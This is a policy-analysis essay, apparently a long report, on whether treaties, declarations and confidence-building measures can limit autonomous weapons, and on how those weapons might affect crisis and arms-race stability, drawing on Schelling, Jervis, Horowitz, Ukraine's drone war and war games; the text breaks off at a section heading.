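# Whether international arms control can limit autonomous weapons and affect strategic stability

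## Background: the weapons, the kinds of arms control and the argument for limits

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. United Nations documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS, and campaigners use "killer robot". Governments have argued for more than ten years over whether to limit such weapons by international agreement. Much of the argument is about civilians and whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill. A smaller part is about whether these weapons would make a crisis between armed rivals more likely to end in war, or a war more likely to turn nuclear, and whether limits would help. Specialists discuss these risks in terms of strategic stability, which is roughly a condition in which neither side has much reason to strike first or to arm in fear of the other.

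Autonomous weapons were in use before the argument over limiting them began. The US Navy installed its first Phalanx in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the Navy mounts on its ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. According to the Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks targets, fires at them and checks whether it has hit, all by itself. The crew decides when to switch it on, and after that nobody approves the individual shots.

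A newer example comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, described drones that lock onto the camera image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact. One pilot told them that a recent strike at 20 kilometres, on what looked like a Russian tank, would have been impossible otherwise. Ukraine maintains that a human must take any decision to strike. Where the pilot picks the target before the link fails, the drone falls just short of the definition above. The Hornet, an American-designed munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, may meet it. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had fired over 10,000 of them into Russia in three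 months of 2026, most with AI guidance and targeting. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) quotes George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, who believes the Hornet can select a truck or armoured vehicle with no connection to its pilot, but says the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear. A treaty inspector would have the same trouble telling whether a person or a program chose the target.

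### Treaties, declarations, confidence-building and self-restraint

States can restrain a weapon in several ways, which differ in how firmly they hold and how hard they are to get.

A binding treaty creates legal obligations only for the states that join it. The usual precedent in this field is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the protocol prohibited those weapons before their use became widespread. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 111 parties to it.

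Governments that sign a political declaration endorse principles without taking on a legal duty. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. It bans nothing, but its signatories hold that military AI must comply with international law and be used within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Forty-seven states had endorsed it by November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

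Confidence-building measures aim to reduce misperception, meaning wrong beliefs about a rival's intentions, its capabilities or the cause of an incident, without restricting the weapons themselves. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments accepted that war might come, but they didn't want a misunderstanding to start it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives this account and separates such measures from arms control proper because nobody gives up a weapon. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, includes both in a single strategy alongside unilateral steps and formal agreements. That wider usage is more helpful for judging what diplomacy can do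 about stability. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a similar channel for AI incidents, though, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it is not clear what kind of incident would justify using it.

In unilateral restraint, a state limits its own weapons without needing a partner. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets testing requirements. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as a commentary in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks notes, so it is looser than outsiders often suppose. It is also easy to undo, which a rival has to allow for when deciding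 how far to trust American self-restraint. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary to object to a presidential memorandum, signed a week earlier, that ordered a rapid update of the directive (Gallego 2026). The memorandum, as quoted by his office, gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

### The convention, the expert group, the Assembly and the Red Cross

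Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon or hazard. A state can join the convention without accepting every protocol, so UNODA counts 128 parties to the convention but only 111 to the laser protocol. A treaty on autonomous weapons within the CCW would be another protocol.

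CCW parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal by objecting. This rule is useful for arms control because any text that passes has at least the acquiescence of the states that build the weapons. But those states can also limit the text to what they already do, or prevent one from being adopted at all.

In 2016 the parties set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. "Experts" is a little misleading, because the members are government delegations and the group also works by consensus. Its mandate up to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025) report of that year's CCW meeting. That wording allowed states to draft a text together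 whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one. The group agreed on basic elements for a definition in September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. In November the parties failed to agree on opening treaty negotiations and gave the group two more years.

The alternative venue is the UN General Assembly, where all UN members have a seat and a majority can pass a resolution, so no single state has a veto. In 2023 Austria and 43 co-sponsors introduced a resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 states supported by the ICRC's count. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can start negotiations on a binding treaty. Klare reports that supporters of a ban were already considering this route in 2023 because objectors had blocked the CCW. States that dislike the resulting treaty would stay out of it.

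The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a good deal of influence in both places, though it has no vote. It is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva, recognised as guardian of the laws of war, and the UN General Assembly has formally acknowledged its part in drafting the CCW. The ICRC promotes what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and regulate the rest by restricting their targets, area, duration and scale of use.

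### The argument in five premises

Advocates of limits on autonomous weapons seldom lay out their full argument about strategic stability. That argument relies on five claims to conclude that arms control would make war between rivals less likely.

1. Autonomous weapons make crises or arms races more dangerous.
2. Negotiators can define the weapons, or the human control they must have, well enough to limit them.
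3. The states that matter would accept limits.
4. States can check one another's compliance, or each has its own reasons to comply.
5. The restraint achieved would reduce the danger in premise 1.

CNAS offers several mechanisms for premise 1. If machines fight faster than people can follow, leaders may be unable to stop a skirmish from growing. A commander cannot recall a weapon whose radio link is down, even after a ceasefire. If a rival's drone fires on a state's ship, the state may not know whether the attack was a deliberate signal or a malfunction. Armed forces that fear falling behind may also cut testing short, which makes malfunctions more likely.

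Under Premise 2, negotiators can either limit a class of hardware, as they did with lasers, or leave the hardware alone and require a certain degree of human judgement over each attack. The choice matters because limits on hardware could cover weapons such as the Phalanx, which meets most definitions of an autonomous weapon. No navy that relies on the Phalanx wants to give it up.

The key phrase in premise 3 is "the states that matter", which for stability means the states that field these weapons against each other. A treaty with a hundred parties but none of the main military powers might do a great deal for humanitarian law while doing very little to stabilize a confrontation in the South China Sea.

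The two halves of premise 4 correspond to two situations. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn from a February 2026 summit on military AI, describes governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. Promises then mean little without verification. Other problems look more like traffic rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to regulate dangerous manoeuvres between their warships, and since neither navy gained from a collision, each had reason to comply without inspections. The need for verification therefore depends on which kind of problem a limit on autonomy addresses.

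Premise 5 is easy to overlook because a signed agreement looks like success. CNAS notes that governments around 1900 correctly foresaw the danger of poison gas and air-delivered weapons, but often wrote rules that did not fit the forms those weapons took. Even when both sides wanted restraint, it frequently collapsed once they were at war.

Since the conclusion needs all five premises, moderate doubt about each adds up. Someone who gave every premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 33 per cent. But the premises are not independent, and their interaction is the main difficulty in designing an agreement. The narrower a rule is, the easier it is to define, accept and check, which helps premises 2 to 4, but the less danger it is likely to remove.

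### Who disputes what

Supporters of a binding treaty accept premises 2 and 4, at least for the worst weapons, and are most open to challenge on premise 3. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them at the CCW in November 2026, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, according to JURIST, a legal news service. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC also support a binding treaty. Many supporters would want the treaty even if premise 1 were false, because their reasons are humanitarian.

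The United States prefers voluntary, non-binding norms. People who take this view can accept premise 1 in full, but they doubt that a treaty would satisfy premises 3 and 4, so they look for measures that work without one. In discussing codes of conduct, CNAS raises a similar concern that a state that holds back because it believes its adversaries are doing the same is exposed if they cheat, and that democracies may be the most exposed because they tend to comply with what they sign. But voluntary norms also have trouble attracting states. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 states that supported the outcome document of the February 2026 summit, compared with more than 60 at the previous summit in 2024. China and the United States both declined to endorse the 2026 document, even though it was non-binding.

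Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. This in effect rejects premise 5, because it implies that a new rule would add nothing. Russia also insists on weighing humanitarian concerns against defence interests, which weakens premise 3. Its position is an incomplete answer to the stability case, because the laws of war govern whom and what a force may attack but barely address whether a lawful attack on a warship will start a larger war.

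Others reject premise 1, arguing that autonomy is not especially destabilising. Some of their best material comes from a January 2021 paper by CNAS researchers, who take the risks seriously. The researchers note that leaders have never had perfect control of human forces either. The Battle of New Orleans, for example, took place after negotiators had signed the peace treaty of the War of 1812, because the news travelled slowly. They also call talk of an "AI arms race" overblown and liken military adoption of AI to the earlier adoption of computers. The historical point still stands, but the one about arms races was made when military spending on AI was modest, and it is harder to sustain now that thousands of AI-guided munitions are flying over Russia.

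A last group would start with nuclear command and control, the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order a launch. Klare recounts asking Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, whether he had any doubts about using AI in these systems. Shanahan replied that nobody in the department was a stronger proponent of AI, "but there is one area where I pause", and that this was it. This group thinks premise 1 is most clearly true where an error could be fatal to everyone. They also find premise 3 most plausible there, since no government gains from a launch it did not order. Their agenda would not restrict most of the weapons in Ukraine.

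### The humanitarian case and the stability case

The two cases for limits share supporters and vocabulary, and diplomats often conflate them. For the humanitarian case, the ICRC cites harm to civilians and combatants, the difficulty of complying with the law when users cannot know exactly what their weapon will strike, and the ethics of letting machines make life-and-death decisions. In their joint appeal of August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the ICRC, called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". An ICRC expert cited in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that anti-personnel autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". These reasons do not depend on relations between rival governments and would apply even to a civil war in a country with no nuclear-armed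 neighbour.

The stability argument for limits concerns how governments might react to autonomous weapons. Klare fears that nuclear weapons could be used accidentally, unintentionally or prematurely in a great-power crisis. A weapon can add to this danger even if it is harmless to civilians. For example, an autonomous munition that hunts air-defence radars in empty country could pass every test in the two-tier approach, and a human may have set its limits with care. But a nuclear-armed state that loses its radars in the first hour of a conventional war may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Klare raises this worry about hypersonic missiles, but it applies to slower weapons too.

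Some rules would both protect people and support strategic stability. A ban on unpredictable weapons would protect bystanders and reduce the incidents that a rival might misread, and limits on area and duration would shorten the time in which a weapon can act on orders that no longer make sense. Other rules would serve only one of these purposes. A prohibition on targeting people would spare lives in infantry warfare but would not restrict the unmanned ships that the US Navy plans to arm with anti-ship missiles. An agreement to keep autonomous vessels out of disputed waters might prevent a war between two navies, but it would not protect a truck driver on a road near Mariupol.

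## Strategic stability and how autonomous weapons could weaken or strengthen it

Premise 1, that autonomous weapons make crises or arms races more dangerous, draws on ideas that nuclear strategists worked out in the 1950s. The economist Thomas Schelling set out one of them in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for RAND, an American defence research institute. He imagined a householder who meets a burglar downstairs at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether two people who reason correctly could end up in a gunfight that neither wants.

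### Crisis stability and the first-strike threshold

A crisis is stable to the extent that neither side has an incentive to strike first. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons would undermine stability. They use a definition from a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, under which a weapon is destabilising if it adds significantly to the incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly before there is time to collect reliable information. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that war can still happen under stable conditions, but only when a government deliberately chooses it.

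A small calculation shows how a weapon can change these incentives. Suppose a state loses nothing if neither side attacks, 60 if it strikes first (because the rival hits back with whatever survives) and 100 if the rival strikes first. Let p be the state's own estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. The state loses 60 for certain if it strikes and 100p on average if it waits, so it does better to strike when p exceeds 0.6. If both sides acquire weapons that destroy more of the enemy's forces in the opening blow, and the first striker then loses only 30, this threshold falls to 0.3.

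If both governments put the chance of attack at 0.4, they wait in the first case and strike in the second, although neither has become more hostile or more suspicious. The first-strike advantage, the gap between the two losses, has grown from 40 to 70. The state can raise the threshold again by sheltering its own forces, which reduces its losses if the rival strikes first.

| Situation | Loss if the state strikes first | Loss if the rival strikes first | Threshold |
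|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| New weapons favour the first striker | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |
| The state shelters its forces | 60 | 75 | 0.8 |
| Both changes together | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |

Transparency can lower p, but it leaves the losses themselves unchanged. A hotline call that lowers p from 0.4 to 0.2 prevents a war even at the lower threshold, but the next false alarm that pushes p past 0.3 brings the danger back. A limit on the weapons can restore the first striker's loss to 60. It may also lower p, since a rival with less to gain from attacking is less likely to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, draws the same general distinction between changing what each side gains or loses by cooperating and changing what each expects the other to do. Better information might also correct an exaggerated fear of what a first strike would destroy,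 but it cannot reduce the actual damage.

Schelling's answer to his own question was more reassuring than the burglar story suggests. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked by surprise minus 0.5. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or because someone launches the attack by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back and their fears do not feed on each other. If it is 80 per cent, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back 0.04, so both attack. This risk therefore does not change either side's choice until it crosses a threshold, after which war is certain.

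However, the risk adds up when machines meet often. Suppose each encounter between two fleets carried a 5 per cent chance that one side's weapons would start a war without orders. Ten encounters would carry a 40 per cent chance and twenty a 64 per cent chance. A government that expected twenty would face a risk above even the higher threshold in the example, and by Schelling's logic it would attack at the start. Real governments do not calculate like this, and 5 per cent is far too high for most patrols. But a malfunction rate that looks tolerable for one mission may not be tolerable over a decade of missions. Schelling also allowed for people who shoot out of nervousness, in which case each side's fear can increase the other's.

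One of Schelling's footnotes implies that a state can benefit from visibly giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack, even if its rival gives up nothing. If the rival is likely to attack by mistake, the state's own capacity for surprise may tempt it to strike first. The rival knows this and strikes too, so both lose. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, therefore treats precautions against surprise attack as part of a sound military policy.

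A treaty that cut the wrong weapons, however, could make an attack more likely. Schelling warned elsewhere in the same book that when the aim is to prevent surprise attack, allowing more missiles can be safer than allowing fewer, contrary to the usual view of disarmament. If each attacking missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying one enemy missile and each side has 50, a surprise attack leaves the victim about ten for retaliation. With 200 on each side, it leaves about forty, which is a much stronger deterrent.

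### Arms races and the spread of autonomy

Arms race stability concerns the years before a crisis. The Office of Technology Assessment described a deployment as destabilising if it is likely to provoke a response that is likely to lead the first side to deploy still more. Jervis explained that this can happen even between states that want only to be safe, because much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. He called this problem the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy before 1914 to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also seize German trade and colonies.

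Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The author favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

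Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for things that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added, as Altmann and Sauer report, that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. Taken at his word, Work would hold back if the rival did, so his remarks fit what Jervis calls a Stag Hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers to cooperate but will leave to chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. Reassurance can be enough to sustain cooperation in a Stag Hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the parties also have to change the payoffs, for example by making cheating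 easier to detect and punish.

Altmann and Sauer expected autonomy to spread quickly and cheaply because it is largely a matter of software. A country that already builds remotely piloted armed drones can add some autonomy using civilian parts, and hackers can steal the code, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs ore, centrifuges and a sustained effort by the state. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Lidar units, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars map their surroundings, had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Armed groups could settle for crude versions that no professional military would accept.

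This part of their forecast has held up well. In 2017 they wrote that autonomous weapons, which they distinguished from automatic defences such as the Phalanx, were not yet operational. Ukraine's Hornets may now meet the definition.

Weapons can spread without making anyone more likely to attack. If they are better for defence than for offence, they can ease the security dilemma. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. They developed it for cyber weapons but thought drone swarms might follow the same pattern. A defender with a few interceptors must leave most sites uncovered, while one with many thousands may be able to cover all of them. The early phase would still be dangerous, and nobody knows how long it would last.

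Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, which Grauer reviews alongside that model, is similarly cautious about arms races. States cannot easily tell how far their rivals have got, because so much of the research has civilian uses. Whether they race depends on whether fear of a rival's progress outweighs officers' unease about weapons they do not fully trust. Horowitz thought autonomous weapons unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term and was less sure about the long term. Seven years of rapid progress in AI and a large drone war have since reduced officers' unease. In his 2026 article he adds that autocrats may be especially keen on robotic forces because they distrust their own soldiers. They would have this incentive even without foreign threats.

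### Speed and opposing algorithms

An autonomous weapon can act without waiting for a radio signal or a human decision. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a severe political crisis, whose software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or react to a sudden turn by the other side's drones. If waiting means losing the swarm, the programmers have reason to let it fire. During the Cold War, officers usually had at least ten minutes to check a false warning of a missile attack, and people used that time to discover the error.

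Speed therefore affects both parts of the threshold calculation by increasing what a side can gain by firing first and making an attack that nobody ordered more likely. Horowitz adds that national leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision may loosen control over nuclear weapons in advance.

Horowitz also sees reasons for restraint. In remarks recorded in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed could bring a faster victory but also a faster defeat. *When Speed Kills*, in Grauer's summary, argues that a government has reason to hesitate before a first strike if it cannot be sure how its own weapons will perform, or how its enemy has programmed the weapons that would respond. This restraint depends on commanders distrusting the technology. In his later article, Horowitz writes that people typically expect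 too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little, and finally learn what it can do. He thinks the danger is greatest in the first stage, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults.

Two programs that each work as intended can together produce a result nobody wanted. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its seller's price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, while the other kept its price just below the first seller's. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they raised both prices by more than a quarter each round.

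The best-known case is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, played an essential role. "Circuit breakers", rules that automatically suspend trading, stopped the slide, and a five-second pause was enough on the futures exchange at the centre of the crash.

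Altmann and Sauer use the crash to illustrate what opposing swarms might do, but they note that the comparison understates the danger. Rival states have no authority above them that could halt their swarms the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. They also cannot test their weapons' software against each other beforehand, whereas trading programs interact every day and engineers can learn from small failures.

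In other ways the comparison with the flash crash exaggerates the danger. Trading programs are all connected to the same market and can react to one another thousands of times a second. Drones have to travel to their targets, carry limited ammunition and cannot reach most of the enemy's forces. Two swarms might destroy each other in a minute, but the fighting would then continue only if somebody ordered it or had already programmed other forces to join in. The flash crash is therefore better evidence that autonomous weapons could start an unplanned skirmish than that they could start an unplanned war. What happens after a skirmish depends largely on how leaders interpret it, which researchers have tried to study with war games.

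### Cheaper attacks and cheaper losses

Autonomous weapons might also make deliberate attacks more attractive. Altmann and Sauer give three reasons. Unmanned forces spare the attacker's soldiers, which makes using force politically easier, especially in democracies. Small drones can be cheap enough to be expendable. Swarms can overwhelm a defence by coming from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones, a type that fighter jets can release in flight. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of the three reasons would be radically new by itself, but they think the combination gives a strong incentive to attack first.

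The opposing argument is that the same absence of a crew can limit escalation, because a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge and no prisoners to recover. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets, then called off the attack, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. One incident cannot establish a rule, and Trump may have had other reasons, but he probably would not have given the same explanation if Iran had killed an American crew.

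Autonomous weapons could make armed incidents more common and also make each one less likely to escalate, so the total risk of escalation depends on the size of both effects. If drones made incidents five times as common and each one a third as likely to escalate, the total risk would rise by two thirds. If incidents only doubled, with the same drop in escalation, the total risk would fall by a third. Nobody has measured either effect for autonomous weapons.

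Advocates of autonomous weapons also argue that robots, which feel no fear and have no instinct for self-preservation, could wait to be sure before shooting back, while a frightened sailor might not. This is plausible for a cheap uncrewed patrol boat that its owner is willing to lose, but less so for the swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, where the side that waits may lose its whole force in the area. Any restraint would have to come from the people who write the rules of engagement, and they would be under pressure to favour speed.

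Autonomy may remove one reason to strike first. Remotely piloted forces need communications, and an enemy gains a great deal if it can cut them at the start of a war. Jacquelyn Schneider, in another article that Grauer reviews, argues that crises are especially unstable when states rely on centralised information networks that a rival can attack. More dispersed networks are safer. Weapons that keep working after they lose contact could reduce the benefit of attacking the network. But as CNAS pointed out, commanders may be unable to call those weapons back.

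### Swarms, undersea drones and nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding some of their weapons, chiefly on submarines and mobile missile launchers. If autonomous weapons could find these forces, they would increase the damage from a surprise attack and reduce the retaliation an attacker would face. This is the most serious change in the threshold calculation because it shifts both losses in favor of striking first.

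On land, drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods while software combined their reports with other intelligence. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could also attack antennas, sensors and air intakes. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, worries about attacks on command centres that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap the analyst James Acton calls "entanglement". The defender may mistake a conventional attack on such a centre for the start of a nuclear one, as with the loss of air-defence radars.

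A state could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and send underwater drones to follow the submarines they detect. Even an unarmed drone can threaten a missile submarine by tracking it and guiding other forces to it.

Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that this would work soon. A tracking drone has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but a small vessel has little room for batteries and sensors. Radio signals barely travel through seawater, so the drone has trouble reporting what it finds. Watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would need to track all of them at once across a large country, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved.

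A larger submarine force is also harder to destroy completely. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only about a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten, if the chances were independent. Britain, however, normally keeps a single missile submarine on patrol, so a pursuer that found it would have found the whole force at sea.

Horowitz acknowledges that his reassurance depends on the pace of technology. He illustrates how uncertain that pace is with a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to conduct mathematical research in about 45 years. AI systems were proving long-open conjectures by the autumn of 2026, so the forecasts sceptics rely on deserve less trust than they did. Better software can extract more from weak sensor signals, although it does not increase a small submarine's battery capacity.

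A government can become dangerous if it merely thinks it might lose its second strike, a point on which Altmann and Sauer agree with Horowitz. Altmann and Sauer argue that the mere possibility of a disarming attack would increase distrust between nuclear-armed states, even if the attacker had little confidence in success. Horowitz's central prediction is that insecure states will take more risks with AI than states confident in their second strike. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted by automation. An American programme to track submarines could therefore push a weaker rival towards riskier nuclear procedures long before the programme succeeded in tracking one.

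Some unmanned systems might strengthen stability. Horowitz notes that a country with few nuclear weapons could make retaliation more reliable by putting some on drones that stay at sea or in the air for months, though it would have to accept a greater risk of accident. Better surveillance can reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack, and cheap interceptors can protect bases. But a camera that shows a rival's launcher is still in its garrison can also help to target it, and interceptors can protect an aggressor from retaliation. The effect of these systems on stability depends on where states put them and what they protect.

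### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service, the SBU, had smuggled into Russia on lorries. The drones took off from wooden cabins on the lorries, close to the airfields. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia had been using to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine.

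The drones' reported autonomy was limited. According to the SBU, pilots steered them through Russia's mobile phone network, and if a drone lost its signal, software flew it along a planned route to a target that people had already designated. This makes them more like the drones that lock onto a pilot's chosen target than like weapons that pick their own. The attack is therefore good evidence of what cheap unmanned weapons can do to nuclear forces, though we can learn little from it about what happens when machines make the decisions.

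In a striking demonstration of vulnerability, a country without nuclear weapons used small drones to destroy part of a nuclear power's bomber fleet, at very low cost and without putting a pilot at risk. Altmann and Sauer had written in 2017 that "motherships" could carry small drones close to their targets, where the drones could damage sensitive military equipment. The motherships they had in mind were aircraft, but this attack used a lorry.

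Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allowed for a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. President Putin told President Trump on 4 June that Russia would have to respond. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but two nights later it fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine. Its defence ministry called the barrage a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for three years, so it is hard to say how much of the barrage was retaliation.

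Sceptics of premise 1 can fairly cite this as evidence that an attack on nuclear-capable forces need not lead to nuclear escalation. It also fits an argument by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, summarised by Grauer, that during the Cold War new technologies rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves. She argues that they more often accelerated pressures that came from political and military decisions.

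But Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers did not involve the fear at the centre of Schelling's theory, that the other side may be about to strike first. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so the chance that a disarming nuclear strike would follow the drones was zero. That is below the threshold at which Russia would have had reason to fire first, however many bombers it lost. Russia could also still retaliate with its land-based missiles and submarines. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft during a confrontation with Russia, or Chinese drones had destroyed American bombers at their base, the country attacked would have had to consider whether a nuclear strike would follow.

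It also helped that the attack was easy to interpret, because people had chosen the targets and the bombers had an obvious role in the war against Ukraine. A swarm authorised to select its own targets might have attacked a nearby nuclear storage site or communications centre, and Ukrainian officials would then have had to persuade Moscow that the strike was unintended.

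## Misperception in crises: what war games, surveys and simulations found

What happens after an unplanned clash depends heavily on what each government believes about the other. A government can misjudge its rival's intentions, for example by expecting an attack that the rival has not planned. It can misjudge capabilities, for example by overestimating how well the rival's underwater drones can find submarines. It can also misjudge the cause of an incident by mistaking a malfunction or a local officer's decision for an order from the top. Lin-Greenberg (2022) describes such a case in *Wargame of Drones*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's authorisation, and the United States came close to striking air-defence sites on the island in return.

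These errors affect the decision to strike first in different ways. A mistake about intentions changes a government's estimate of the chance of attack, while a mistake about capabilities changes what it expects to lose. A mistake about cause can lead to a mistake about intentions, because a government that reads a software fault as a deliberate shot will expect more shots. Specialists call escalation accidental when a conflict grows because of an act nobody in authority intended, and inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line that the side responsible did not know the other side had.

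Autonomous weapons have played a part in hardly any crises between rival powers, so researchers study fictional ones. In a war game, people take the roles of officials or officers and decide what to do in a crisis. In a survey experiment, each person reads a randomly assigned version of a short scenario and picks a response. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute differences in the responses to differences between the versions. War games can use the same method. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes randomised games from early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. The designers varied how much the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, which isolates the effect of misperceiving capabilities.

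### A war game with autonomous systems

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game of a conventional conflict in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. A side that lets a machine decide whether to fire has made it harder for itself to back down, and a rival who knows this may prefer not to test it. But a rival cannot see a software setting the way it can see a destroyer leave port, so the signal may never arrive, while the added risk remains. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. These problems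 mainly concern misperception of intentions.

This was one exploratory game, and RAND recommended playing more scenarios. A single game can show that fast machines may lead players to an outcome they did not intend, but not how often that would happen or whether the same players would have reached that outcome with crewed ships and aircraft.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

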